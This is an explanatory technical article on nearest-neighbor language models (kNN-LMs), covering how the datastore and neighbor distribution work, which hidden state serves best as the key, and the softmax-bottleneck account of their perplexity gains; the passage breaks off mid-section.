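# Why nearest-neighbor language models beat their base models on perplexity

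## How a nearest-neighbor language model works and what needs explaining

A nearest-neighbor language model, or kNN-LM, predicts the next word of a text by mixing two sets of probabilities. One set comes from an ordinary trained language model. To get the other, the system searches a large collection of text for passages that resemble the current one and tallies the words that followed them. The k in the name is the number of passages it retrieves. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced the design in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) and reported that it predicted unseen Wikipedia text better than the trained model alone. The improvement appeared even when the collection held only the model's training text, and this case has proved hard to explain.

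### Next-token prediction and hidden states

A language model takes a stretch of text (the context) and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The draft textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, given the context "So long and thanks for", assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can predict.

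Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of identical blocks. At each position in the text, the network holds a vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers), called a hidden state, which each block revises. The chapter *Transformers* in the same textbook describes the steps inside a block. First, an attention layer brings in information from earlier positions. Then a feed-forward layer, itself a small network, processes each position separately. Before each of these layers, a step called layer normalization rescales the vector to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned gain and offset.

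The output layer, which follows the last block, multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Two hidden states from the last block matter for kNN-LMs. The attention-side state is the normalized vector that enters the feed-forward layer. The output state is the vector that leaves that layer. The base model, which is the trained language model without retrieval, makes its prediction from the output state.

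### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. For each token in that text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, then exponentiate:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid c_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $c_t$ is the context before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, the average inside the brackets is in nats.

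The textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* uses an example language with three words, red, green and blue. A model that assigns each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text, equivalent to guessing at random among three words. A second model assigns 0.8 to red and 0.1 to each of the others. Its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89, because it gave a high probability to every word except the last.

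If a model gives probability zero to a token that occurs in the text, the logarithm diverges and the perplexity of the whole text is infinite. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, since predicting word pieces is a different task from predicting whole words. *N-gram Language Models* cautions that lower perplexity usually goes along with better performance in applications but does not guarantee it.

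### Building the datastore

A kNN-LM starts from a finished base model and a collection of text. The base model reads through the text once, with its weights frozen. At every position the system saves two things: a hidden state that represents the context so far (the key), and the token that came next (the value). From "so long and thanks for all" it would save, among others, a key for "so long and thanks" with the value "for", and a key for "so long and thanks for" with the value "all". The datastore is the full set of these pairs. Let $f(c)$ be the hidden state that the base model computes for context $c$. Number the stored tokens from 1 to $N_{ds}$, and write $c_i$ for the context that comes before token $w_i$. Then

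$$\text{datastore} = \{(k_1, v_1), \ldots, (k_{N_{ds}}, v_{N_{ds}})\}, \qquad k_i = f(c_i), \quad v_i = w_i$$

Khandelwal and colleagues used the attention-side state as the key. Their base model was a transformer with 16 blocks, hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 247 million parameters (trained numbers). Their main datastore had one entry for each of the 103 million training tokens in WikiText-103, a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia. Each key was computed from at least 1,536 tokens of preceding text, so it can reflect an article's topic as well as the last few words.

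The pass over the text takes a fraction of the compute needed for one round of training on it. Storage is the bigger problem. *MLP Memory* (2025), a later attempt to replace the datastore with a trained network, reports that the datastore for WikiText-103 takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even with GPT2-small, which has little more than 100 million parameters.

### Retrieving neighbors and mixing

Given a new context $x$, the base model computes a distribution over next tokens, $p_{LM}$, and the hidden state $f(x)$, which serves as the query. The system then looks for the stored keys closest to the query. Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved $k = 1024$ keys and measured closeness by squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of two vectors. Searching all 103 million keys for every predicted token would be slow, so they used FAISS, a software library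 that groups the keys into clusters and searches only the most promising ones.

Each retrieved neighbor gets a weight by a softmax over negative distances, and neighbors with the same next token pool their weights. The result is the neighbor distribution:

$$p_{kNN}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{(k_i, v_i) \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}[v_i = y]\; e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}}{\sum_{(k_j, v_j) \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(k_j, f(x))}}$$

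Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of retrieved neighbors, $d$ is the squared distance, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[v_i = y]$ is 1 when the neighbor's stored token is $y$ and 0 otherwise. Because of the exponential, increasing a neighbor's squared distance by one unit divides its weight by about 2.7, and increasing it by ten units divides its weight by about 22,000.

Pooling can add a good deal to a word's total weight. In one example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the context ends with "Bizet's" and the next word is "Carmen". The closest neighbor, also followed by "Carmen", has a weight of 0.356. Another neighbor adds 0.069, and neighbors not shown in the paper bring the total for "Carmen" to 0.624.

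The last step mixes the two distributions with an interpolation weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{kNN}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{LM}(y \mid x)$$

Mixing of this kind is much older than neural networks. *N-gram Language Models* describes word-counting models that average predictions based on the previous two words, the previous one and none at all, with weights fit on held-out text. Khandelwal and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ on held-out text and found 0.25 best for WikiText-103. Choosing it on the training text would not work if the datastore came from that text, because each context would find its own entry at distance zero, with the correct next word attached, and the best $\lambda$ would be near 1.

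The method has barely changed since. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026), a study of grammatical knowledge in language models, follows the same steps and adds only a temperature, which divides the distances before the exponential. Raising the temperature flattens the neighbor distribution.

With 1,024 neighbors, at most 1,024 different tokens can have non-zero probability under $p_{kNN}$, and usually far fewer do, since neighbors tend to agree. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that neighbor distributions typically give non-zero probability to only two or three tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,257. Some distributions are much flatter. For a sentence about a mushroom that continues "In age, it", Khandelwal and colleagues show one in which the top neighbor has a weight of only 0.031. But most tokens still get zero probability, so the neighbor distribution could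 not work as a language model by itself, and its perplexity on any realistic text is infinite. The mixture avoids this problem because the base model gives every token at least some probability.

### One prediction worked through

The main example in Khandelwal and colleagues comes from a test passage about the Natives, a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s. The passage ends "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The base model gave that word a probability of 0.124. The table below lists four of the neighbors that the search returned, with their weights. The last column, calculated from the weights, shows how much larger each neighbor's squared distance from the query is than the closest neighbor's.

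| End of the stored context | Next word | Weight | Extra squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warbrick had a lasting impact on the" | development | 0.998 | 0 |
| "Glebe immediately made a big impact on the" | district | 0.00012 | 9.0 |
| "others contend that his impact on the" | game | 0.000034 | 10.3 |
| "The series has had a significant impact on the" | development | 0.00000092 | 13.9 |

All four neighbors end in the same three words, so a method that matched only those words could not rank them. The hidden states separate them sharply. The top neighbor, from another passage about the same team, gets nearly all the weight. The fourth neighbor also has the right next word and shares the phrase "significant impact on the" with the test passage, but it is about a series with anime and manga adaptations and gets almost no weight.

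So $p_{kNN}$ for "development" is 0.998, and with $\lambda = 0.25$ the mixed probability is

$$0.25 \times 0.998 + 0.75 \times 0.124 \approx 0.34$$

The negative log-probability of the right word falls by about one nat on this token, from 2.09 to 1.07. When retrieval fails completely and $p_{kNN}$ gives the right word zero probability, the mixed probability is three quarters of the base model's, so the negative log-probability rises by $-\ln 0.75$, or 0.29 nats. This is the largest increase a bad retrieval can cause at this value of $\lambda$. One success like "development" more than offsets three complete failures, which partly explains how such a crude second predictor can be useful.

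### The result that needs explaining

Khandelwal and colleagues' base model had a perplexity of 18.65 on the WikiText-103 test text. Adding a datastore built from the model's own training text lowered perplexity to 16.12 without further training, which was the best published result on that benchmark at the time. Loss fell by 0.146 nats per token, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from 5.4% to 6.2%.

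This improvement is surprising for three reasons. First, the base model had already trained on every passage in the datastore, and training reduces the average negative log-probability of the next token, which is the same quantity that perplexity reports on held-out text. Second, the base model itself computed the keys, so they don't come from a stronger model. Third, the neighbor distribution was never trained to predict anything. It is computed by applying a fixed formula to saved vectors and has infinite perplexity by itself, yet mixing it in improves the trained model's predictions.

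The datastore's 103 million keys, of 1,024 numbers each, contain about 105 billion numbers, more than 400 times the number of parameters in the base model. A datastore of that size can keep details of the training text that the weights have lost. Size alone does not explain why those details help to predict the test text, which consists of other articles, since models that fit their training text too closely usually do worse on new text.

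The test articles are also not entirely new, because Wikipedia repeats text across articles. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) reports that removing from the datastore sequences of eight or more tokens that also occur in the evaluation text raises the kNN-LM's test perplexity from 16.12 to 18.05, compared with 18.65 for the base model. About three quarters of the gain on the test text, and a little under two thirds on the validation text, therefore depends on passages with long verbatim overlaps. But the base model was trained on those passages too, so an explanation is still needed for why it predicts their continuations less well than a lookup does.

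The improvement that needs explaining is the one from a same-text datastore, which is built from the text the base model trained on. An improvement from a new-text datastore, which contains other text, is much less surprising because it adds facts, names and phrasings that were not in the base model's training data. For example, when Khandelwal and colleagues gave a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia a datastore of about 3 billion tokens, its test perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73. That gain combines the benefit of new information with whatever makes a same-text datastore work, so isolating the second effect requires a same-text datastore.

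### The neighbor term as a second output layer

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, set out to find which part of the system produces the same-text gain. Their starting point is a resemblance between the two halves of the mixture. The base model's output layer compares a hidden state with one vector per vocabulary token and applies a softmax. The neighbor lookup compares a hidden state with one vector per *stored* token and applies a softmax. One can therefore treat the datastore as a second, enormous output layer in which each vocabulary token has many rows, one for each time it occurred in the text. In symbols:

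$$P = (1-\lambda)\,\text{softmax}(W_{sm} \cdot h_{sm}) \;+\; \lambda\, M\,\text{softmax}\big(\text{mask-to-}k(W_{ds} \otimes h_{ds})/\tau\big)$$

The first term is the base model. $W_{sm}$ is its output matrix, with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $h_{sm}$ is the output state. In the second term:

- $W_{ds}$ holds the keys, one row for each of the $N_{ds}$ stored tokens.
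- $h_{ds}$ is the query, the hidden state that the system compares with the keys.
- $\otimes$ is the measure of similarity, such as negative squared distance or the inner product (multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results).
- mask-to-$k$ keeps the scores of $k$ chosen rows and sets all others to minus infinity, so that they get zero probability after the softmax.
- $\tau$ is the temperature.
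- $M$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that adds up the probabilities of all rows with the same next token.

For the four neighbors in the table above, the row of $M$ for "development" would be (1, 0, 0, 1), the row for "district" (0, 1, 0, 0) and the row for "game" (0, 0, 1, 0). The second term equals the neighbor distribution of Khandelwal and colleagues when the query is the attention-side state, the similarity is negative squared distance, $k = 1024$ and $\tau = 1$.

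Even the choice of similarity separates the two halves less than it appears to. For a stored key $w$ and a query $h$,

$$-\lVert w - h \rVert^2 = 2\,w \cdot h - \lVert w \rVert^2 - \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves twice the inner product minus a fixed penalty that grows with the key's length, which is an ordinary output layer with a bias for each row.

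Written this way, the kNN-LM differs from its base model in a few parts, any of which could explain the gain. The figures for rows come from Xu and colleagues, who trained their own base model on WikiText-103.

| Part | Base model's output layer | Neighbor term |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | about 33,000 | about 150 million |
| Origin of the rows | training | copied hidden states |
| Hidden state used | output state | attention-side state |
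| Similarity | inner product | negative squared distance |
| Temperature | 1 | adjustable, 1 in the original system |
| Rows that count | all | 1,024, found by approximate search |

The candidate explanations mostly follow from these differences:

- The attention-side state may contain usable information about the context that the output state lacks.
- The huge number of rows may allow predictions that the base model's smaller output layer cannot express, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.
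- Approximate search sometimes misses the true nearest neighbors, and this imprecision may keep the neighbor term from fitting the training text too closely.
- The temperature may happen to give the neighbor distribution a degree of confidence that mixes well with the base model's.
- Averaging two predictors often helps when they make different errors, whether or not one of them retrieves anything.
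- The datastore may serve as a memory for the long tail, the many words, names and patterns that each occur too rarely for training to fix them in the weights.
- Training sentences often include details with no bearing on the next word, and a lookup may cope better than the trained weights do when those details are absent.

Several of these explanations could be true together. Adding a datastore changes every row of the table at once, so the fall in perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 doesn't show which ones are. Xu and colleagues varied the parts separately. Their base model had 268 million parameters and a vocabulary of word pieces instead of whole words, and adding the datastore lowered its perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17. These scores can't be compared directly with those of Khandelwal and colleagues because the vocabularies differ, but the relative gain is similar, at about 12% compared with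 14%.

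## The hidden state used as the key

Every hidden state in a transformer depends on the context, so a kNN-LM could use any of them as its key. In Khandelwal and colleagues' system, the attention-side state improved perplexity about twice as much as the output state did, even though the base model makes predictions from the output state. Xu and colleagues later attributed just over half of the same-text gain to using the attention-side state in addition to the output state, and they recovered that part of the gain without a datastore.

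### Where the two states come from

The last block receives one vector per position from the block below it. Call these vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_t$, where $t$ is the position whose next token the model has to predict. The block then computes

$$a_t = h_t + \text{Attention}\big(\text{LN}(h_1), \ldots, \text{LN}(h_t)\big)$$

$$s_t = \text{LN}(a_t)$$

$$o_t = a_t + \text{FeedForward}(s_t)$$

LN is layer normalization, with separate learned gains and offsets in each of the two places it occurs. The attention-side state is $s_t$ and the output state is $o_t$. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same steps for GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

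The feed-forward layer's only input is the vector at the current position. The layer multiplies this vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, 2020). In Khandelwal and colleagues' model, the first matrix expands the vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, and the second shrinks it back to 1,024.

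So the output state $o_t$ depends only on $a_t$. The attention-side state $s_t$ keeps nearly all the information in $a_t$, because normalization removes only the vector's mean and standard deviation, two numbers out of 1,024. The output state can therefore contain almost nothing about the context that the attention-side state lacks. It could contain less, since the feed-forward layer between $s_t$ and $o_t$ could erase details.

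### Six candidate keys

Khandelwal and colleagues built datastores from six different states of the last block, retrieved 1,024 neighbors each time and tuned $\lambda$ separately for each key. The base model's perplexity on the validation text was 17.96. The mixtures scored as follows:

| Vector used as the key | Before layer normalization | After layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the attention layer | 17.14 | 16.76 |
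| Input to the feed-forward layer | 17.06 | **16.06** |
| Output of the block | 17.07 | 17.01 |

All six keys lower perplexity. The normalized input to the feed-forward layer, which is computed after attention, lowers it by 1.90, and the block's output lowers it by 0.89. Keys from the second-last block showed a similar pattern with slightly worse scores. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that the feed-forward layer mainly predicts the next word, while the attention layer does more to represent the context.

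The table only partly supports this. Before normalization, the three positions in the block perform almost equally well, and the feed-forward input does no better than the output. The feed-forward input has an advantage only after normalization, which lowers perplexity by 1.00 there, compared with 0.38 at the attention layer's input and 0.06 at the output. Because normalization removes almost no information, the 1.00 gain must come mostly from how the vectors are arranged in space, not from what they contain.

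Layer normalization could help in at least two ways. First, its learned gains rescale each dimension, and training has adjusted them to suit the next layer. This matters because Euclidean distance counts every dimension equally, so a few dimensions with large values can determine which neighbors are closest. Second, layer normalization changes the overall scale of the vectors. Doubling every number in every vector multiplies all squared distances by four, which affects the neighbor distribution in the same way as dividing the temperature by four. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each key but left the temperature at 1, so some of the keys in the table may have scored badly only because their vectors were too long or too short.

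However, the same state has also worked well as the key in other models. *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2022) compares four states from the last layer of GPT-2, using 1,000 neighbors and 100,000 test tokens from unseen Wikipedia documents. The output of the second layer normalization, which is again $s_t$, gave the best perplexity (23.61) and had the largest interpolation weight of the four, though only 0.1. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) also takes its keys from just before the final feed-forward layer, in models with seven or eight billion parameters such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

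Li and colleagues propose a geometric reason for the choice, which is that good keys are spread out. They took random 512-token passages from the WikiText-103 validation text, recorded the hidden states at each passage's last token, and computed the average cosine distance between all pairs. This distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For GPT2-small, the average over 100 passages was 0.83 on the attention side and 0.24 at the output. For GPT2-large, it was 0.80 on the attention side and 0.68 at the output. Contexts whose vectors point in nearly the same direction are presumably harder to tell apart.

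According to their equations, however, Li and colleagues measured $a_t$, the vector *before* the second normalization. In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiment, that vector was no better as a key than the block's output (perplexity of 17.06 against 17.07). The two experiments used different models, so the results don't directly conflict, but spread alone doesn't seem enough to make a good key.

### Is judging similarity easier than predicting?

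A language model has to turn the context into a vector, then turn the vector into a prediction. Based on their results, Khandelwal and colleagues conjectured that the first problem is easier and that existing models are much better at it. For example, any English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should have essentially the same continuations, even one who can't name a novel by Dickens.

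A base model might be in that speaker's position, placing the two openings close together but giving low probability to every title. That closeness is enough for a lookup to find the other opening in the datastore and copy the title that followed it, so the model's weights don't have to store the link between the author and the book.

The conjecture fits the same-text gain, and it fits the finding that the best key comes from just before the last feed-forward layer. But it is hard to test as stated, because "easier" has no measure attached. Khandelwal and colleagues never scored the model's similarity judgments separately from the predictions that resulted. Nor did the base model receive any training in similarity as such. Its training objective was next-word prediction throughout, and the useful distances between contexts are a by-product. (Training a similarity function directly was one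 of their suggestions for future work.)

The conjecture also implies that the gain comes from comparing the new context with stored contexts. If much of the gain came from some other use of the same hidden state, the conjecture would explain less of it.

### Two states and two measures of similarity

Xu and colleagues tested both hidden states with both similarity measures, using a full-size datastore and tuning $\lambda$ for each combination. Their base model had a perplexity of 21.750.

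| Key | Similarity | Best $\lambda$ | Perplexity of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-side state | squared distance | 0.271 | 19.174 |
| Attention-side state | inner product | 0.266 | **19.095** |
| Output state | squared distance | 0.065 | 20.734 |
| Output state | inner product | 0.050 | 21.101 |

Changing the state changes perplexity by 1.56 points with squared distance and 2.01 with the inner product. Changing the measure changes it by 0.08 for one state and 0.37 for the other, in opposite directions. The tuned weights also depend mainly on the state. The best mixture takes only 5% or 6.5% of its probability from the neighbors when the output state is the key, compared with about 27% for the attention-side state.

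Layer normalization probably explains why the choice of measure matters so little for the attention-side state. Squared distance ranks keys as the inner product does, except that it penalizes longer keys, so the two measures rank keys of equal length in the same order. Normalization gives every 1,024-dimensional vector a length of exactly 32 before applying the gain and offset, so attention-side states have nearly equal lengths. Nothing forces the output states to have similar lengths, so under the inner product an unusually long one can score highly for queries it doesn't closely resemble.

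Khandelwal and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that squared distance worked better than the inner product, whereas Xu and colleagues found a tiny advantage for the inner product. The gain doesn't depend on using one measure in the base model and a different one in the neighbor term. To test that possibility a second way, Xu and colleagues kept the words that the search returned but scored each by the squared distance between the query and the base model's own output vector for that word. Adding this component didn't help with either hidden state.

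The worst of the four combinations uses the same hidden state and measure as the base model. Xu and colleagues concluded that the neighbor term helps most when it has a "different view" of the data from the base model. These four results alone can't establish this, because every combination also uses a datastore of about 150 million entries.

### An ordinary output layer in place of the datastore

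To separate the state from the datastore, Xu and colleagues removed the datastore. They froze the base model and added a randomly initialized output matrix the same size as the model's own, with one row per vocabulary token. They trained this matrix to predict the next word from the attention-side state, using the same training text and loss as before, then mixed its predictions with the base model's. The new matrix has about 34 million numbers, compared with about 150 billion in the datastore, and predicting with it requires no search.

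They also trained a matrix of the same size on the output state. The table below compares both matrices with the datastores that use the same state and the inner product. Its last column gives what Xu and colleagues call the oracle perplexity, which uses, for each test token, the higher of the probabilities that the base model and the second predictor gave the correct word. No real system could do this, because it requires knowing the correct word in advance, but it shows how often the second predictor is right where the base model is wrong.

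| Second predictor | State | Alone | Mixed with base model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datastore | attention-side | infinite | 19.095 | 14.077 |
| Trained matrix | attention-side | 22.584 | 20.353 | 16.954 |
| Datastore | output | infinite | 21.101 | 16.254 |
| Trained matrix | output | 20.920 | 20.694 | 18.772 |

By itself, the matrix trained on the attention-side state has a perplexity of 22.584, worse than the base model's 21.750. Mixing the two lowers perplexity to 20.353.

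Mixing a model with a worse predictor can lower its perplexity. Suppose the base model gives the correct words at two test positions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, while a second predictor gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The second predictor is worse, with a perplexity of 5.00 against 4.47. An equal mixture gives 0.3 and 0.25, for a perplexity of 3.65. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of each probability, which falls steeply near zero, so raising the second word from 0.1 to 0.25 helps more than lowering the first from 0.5 to 0.3 hurts.

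### Where the 55% comes from

The trained matrix lowers perplexity by $21.750 - 20.353 = 1.397$. Xu and colleagues state that this is about 55% of the gain from a kNN-LM. The exact share depends on which kNN-LM is the reference:

| Reference kNN-LM | Perplexity | Gain over base model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 19.095 | 2.655 | 52.6% |
| Squared distance | 19.174 | 2.576 | 54.2% |
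| Squared distance, exact search | 19.735 | 2.015 | 69.3% |

The published figure is closest to the second row, which uses the original similarity measure. The first row is arguably the fairer comparison, since the trained matrix also uses the inner product. Measured in nats instead of perplexity points, the shares in the first two rows are 51% and 53%, so "about half" is a safe description. The last row uses the true nearest neighbors and their exact distances, which happens to make the kNN-LM worse and so raises the share.

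The 55% may not come entirely from combining two different hidden states, which is how Xu and colleagues explain it. The matrix trained on the *output* state, which adds no new state, also gives a mixture that beats the base model, by 1.056 points, or three quarters of the improvement from the attention-side matrix. On this comparison, switching to the attention-side state adds only the remaining 0.341 points, about 13% of the kNN-LM's gain.

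That probably understates it, because the two matrices help in different ways. The one trained on the output state is a better output layer than the original. It scores 20.920 alone, which suggests that retraining an output layer after the rest of the network has stopped changing helps by itself. Mixing it with the base model lowers perplexity by only another 0.226. The matrix trained on the attention-side state predicts poorly alone, so nearly all its benefit comes from being mixed with something else. An obvious next experiment, which Xu and colleagues' tables don't include, would mix the two new matrices without the original output layer. If the result were still far below 20.920, the case for a second state would be much stronger.

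### Lost information or different errors

Even if the attention-side state accounts for most of the 1.397-point improvement, it could help for either of two reasons. The last feed-forward layer may discard information about the context that is useful for prediction, and the second output matrix may recover it. Or the two states may contain much the same information, and predictors trained on them may just make different mistakes.

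Xu and colleagues' control can't distinguish between these. The attention-side matrix alone gave a perplexity of 22.584, which shows only that a single matrix can't extract as much from $s_t$ as the base model does with a feed-forward layer and an output matrix together. A lower perplexity would have been good evidence of discarded information. A more powerful network might extract more, and *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (Chiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) and *MLP Memory* both describe deeper networks trained on the keys.

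The oracle scores support the explanation based on different errors. The attention-side matrix predicts worse than the other trained matrix, but its oracle perplexity is much better (16.954 against 18.772), so it more often succeeds where the base model fails. This doesn't require discarded information, since mixing in a separately trained copy of the base model also lowers perplexity.

Different errors aren't sufficient either. The datastore built from output states has an even better oracle perplexity, 16.254, but its mixture is the worst in the table. Its good predictions come with too many bad ones, and a fixed $\lambda$ gives both the same weight.

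Chiang and colleagues tested whether a base model's final layers can produce a kNN-LM's predictions. Their base model had a perplexity of 20.13, which a datastore lowered to 16.92. For each test context, they replaced the vector that normally enters the last feed-forward layer with one found by gradient descent, so that the frozen final layers would reproduce the kNN-LM's distribution as closely as possible. The predictions made from these substitute vectors had a perplexity of 16.78. So the last feed-forward layer doesn't prevent the model from predicting as well as the kNN-LM if it receives the right input.

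This rules out a fixed obstruction in the final layers, but it doesn't show that the real attention-side state contains the necessary information. Each substitute vector was chosen to match the kNN-LM's distribution, so the information came from the datastore. Chiang and colleagues say they don't know why the earlier layers fail to produce such vectors.

A repeat of the search with a much smaller step size, stopped after 100 steps, reached a perplexity of 16.70 by adjusting the vector just before the output matrix, but only 19.97 by adjusting the one before the feed-forward stage. The last feed-forward layer may therefore weaken the training signal that reaches the layers below it. In a further test, a model without that layer learned faster early in training. A weaker signal could partly explain why the base model underuses what its earlier layers compute, but a difference in early training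 speed does not establish a difference in final perplexity.

In Xu and colleagues' results, the choice of state changes the mixture's perplexity by 0.34 points for trained matrices and by 2.01 points for datastores with the same measure of similarity. A trained matrix can learn to ignore unhelpful directions in the hidden state, but a lookup uses the vectors unchanged. The attention-side state thus seems to be especially good for comparing contexts, as Khandelwal and colleagues supposed, and only slightly better than the output state as the input to a second output layer. The choice of state also can't account for the whole gain, because the datastore's mixture is still 1.26 points better than the trained matrix's when both use the attention-side state and the inner product.

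## The datastore as a larger output layer

The clearest difference between the datastore and a trained output matrix is size. The datastore has about 150 million rows, compared with 33,000 in the matrix. Xu and colleagues hypothesized that the extra rows allow predictions that an ordinary output layer cannot express, but their experiments gave this idea little support. Chiang and colleagues later showed that an ordinary output layer can come very close to the kNN-LM's predictions if it receives the right hidden state.

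### The softmax bottleneck

A very small model is enough to show the problem. Suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, and the vocabulary has three words, "left", "middle" and "right", whose output vectors are −1, 0 and 1. The output layer multiplies $h$ by each vector, so the scores are $-h$, $0$ and $h$. For both outer words to be likelier than "middle", $-h$ and $h$ would both have to be greater than zero, which is impossible. Whatever the value of $h$, the probabilities satisfy

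$$p(\text{left}) \times p(\text{right}) = p(\text{middle})^2$$

If a context is followed by "left" half the time and "right" the other half, the best available hidden state is $h = 0$, which gives each word a probability of one third, for a perplexity of 3. A model that could produce any distribution would reach 2. A deeper network or longer training can't close the gap, because they only change $h$. Moving the output vectors could close it, but all contexts share them, so an arrangement that suits this context may worsen the predictions for another.

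Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved a general version of this limit. Imagine a table $A$ with one row per context and one column per token, in which each entry is the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. The model's version of the table is

$$\log P = H W^\top - z\,\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here $H$ has one row of $d$ numbers for each context (the hidden states), $W$ is the output matrix, $z$ holds one normalizing constant per context, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has, meaning rows that you can't build by scaling and adding the others. Since $HW^\top$ passes through only $d$ dimensions, its rank is at most $d$. Subtracting the constants adds at most one, so

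$$\text{rank}(\log P) \le d + 1$$

If the rank of the true table $A$ is greater than $d + 1$, the model must get at least one context wrong, no matter how good the network that computes $H$ is. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. In the three-word example, $d$ is 1, so the model's table has a rank of at most 2, while the true table could have a rank of 3.

Yang and colleagues hypothesized that real language has a high rank, but the proof doesn't establish this, since nobody has access to the true probabilities. They argued that predictions depend on context in subtle ways. For example, "North" often comes before "Korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also argued that a low rank would mean that a few hundred basic meanings could generate all the others by weighted averaging, and they knew of nothing in linguistics or cognitive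 science resembling such a set. In principle, the rank could be as high as the size of the vocabulary, which is about 33,000 for Xu and colleagues' model, compared with hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

Real output vectors can also have the kind of regular arrangement that causes trouble in the small example. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the case of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors form a parallelogram. If they form it exactly, the vectors for "king" and "woman" add up to the same total as those for "queen" and "man". The scores then do too, for every hidden state, which means that

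$$p(\text{king}) \times p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen}) \times p(\text{man})$$

After a sentence that mentions a king and a woman, either "king" or "woman" may be a good guess for the next reference. But the model can't make both words more likely than both "queen" and "man".

### How stored keys escape the limit

In the three-word model, suppose the datastore has two keys equally close to the query, one followed by "left" and the other by "right". The neighbor distribution assigns 0.5 to each of these outer words and 0 to "middle". Mixing it with the base model's three equal probabilities at $\lambda = 0.25$ gives 0.375 for each outer word and 0.25 for "middle". Both outer words are now more likely than "middle", and perplexity on this context falls from 3 to 2.67.

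This works because a key's position depends on the context it came from, not on the word that followed. So "left" and "right" can have keys side by side even though their output vectors are at opposite ends of the line. In Xu and colleagues' datastore, the average vocabulary token has about 4,500 keys (they round this to 5,000), and common tokens have far more, so two dissimilar words can have neighboring keys in many places.

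The datastore's extra flexibility comes from exponentiating the scores and adding up the results for each token. Keys and queries both have 1,024 numbers, so a matrix of their inner products has a rank of at most 1,024 no matter how many keys there are. Xu and colleagues were therefore not quite right to attribute the flexibility to a higher rank of the scores. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not a linear function of the hidden state, so the bound on rank does not apply to the log-probabilities.

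Mixing two distributions has the same effect, so the base model mixed with a single trained output matrix also escapes the bound, at least in principle. It still does worse than the kNN-LM. If capacity explains the remaining difference, the datastore must either exceed the bound by much more or make better use of the extra capacity.

Yang and colleagues had already pointed out that nonparametric models, such as n-gram models, can represent any distribution given enough entries. They didn't recommend this approach, since such models generalize poorly, and they doubted that mixing one with a neural network would work well. A kNN-LM is a similar mixture, but it compares hidden states instead of exact words.

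### Shrinking the datastore

If the datastore helps because it has many rows, a smaller one should help less. Xu and colleagues tested this by keeping random subsets of the keys, from 5% up to the full set. Perplexity fell almost linearly as the share of keys increased, and adding more keys still helped at 90%. With 5% of the keys, which take up 15 gigabytes instead of 293, the kNN-LM still beat the base model. The pattern was the same with exact and approximate search.

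This is the best evidence for the capacity hypothesis, but it has another explanation. Each key is both a row in an output layer and a record of one particular passage, so removing a key removes both. A subset with half the keys has half as many chances to include a passage like the one in the test text.

The shape of the curve arguably fits the second explanation better. Even the 5% datastore has about 7.5 million keys, or more than 220 per vocabulary token on average. The rank of the log-probability table can't exceed the size of the vocabulary, so if rank were the main constraint, a small datastore should provide most of the benefit. If the stored passages themselves are useful, each additional share of the keys should bring a steady gain.

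### Several trained vectors per token

To separate the effect of the number of rows from the effect of their contents, Xu and colleagues used trained output matrices with several rows per token instead of one. The layer applies a softmax over all the rows and adds up the probabilities of each token's rows, as a datastore does.

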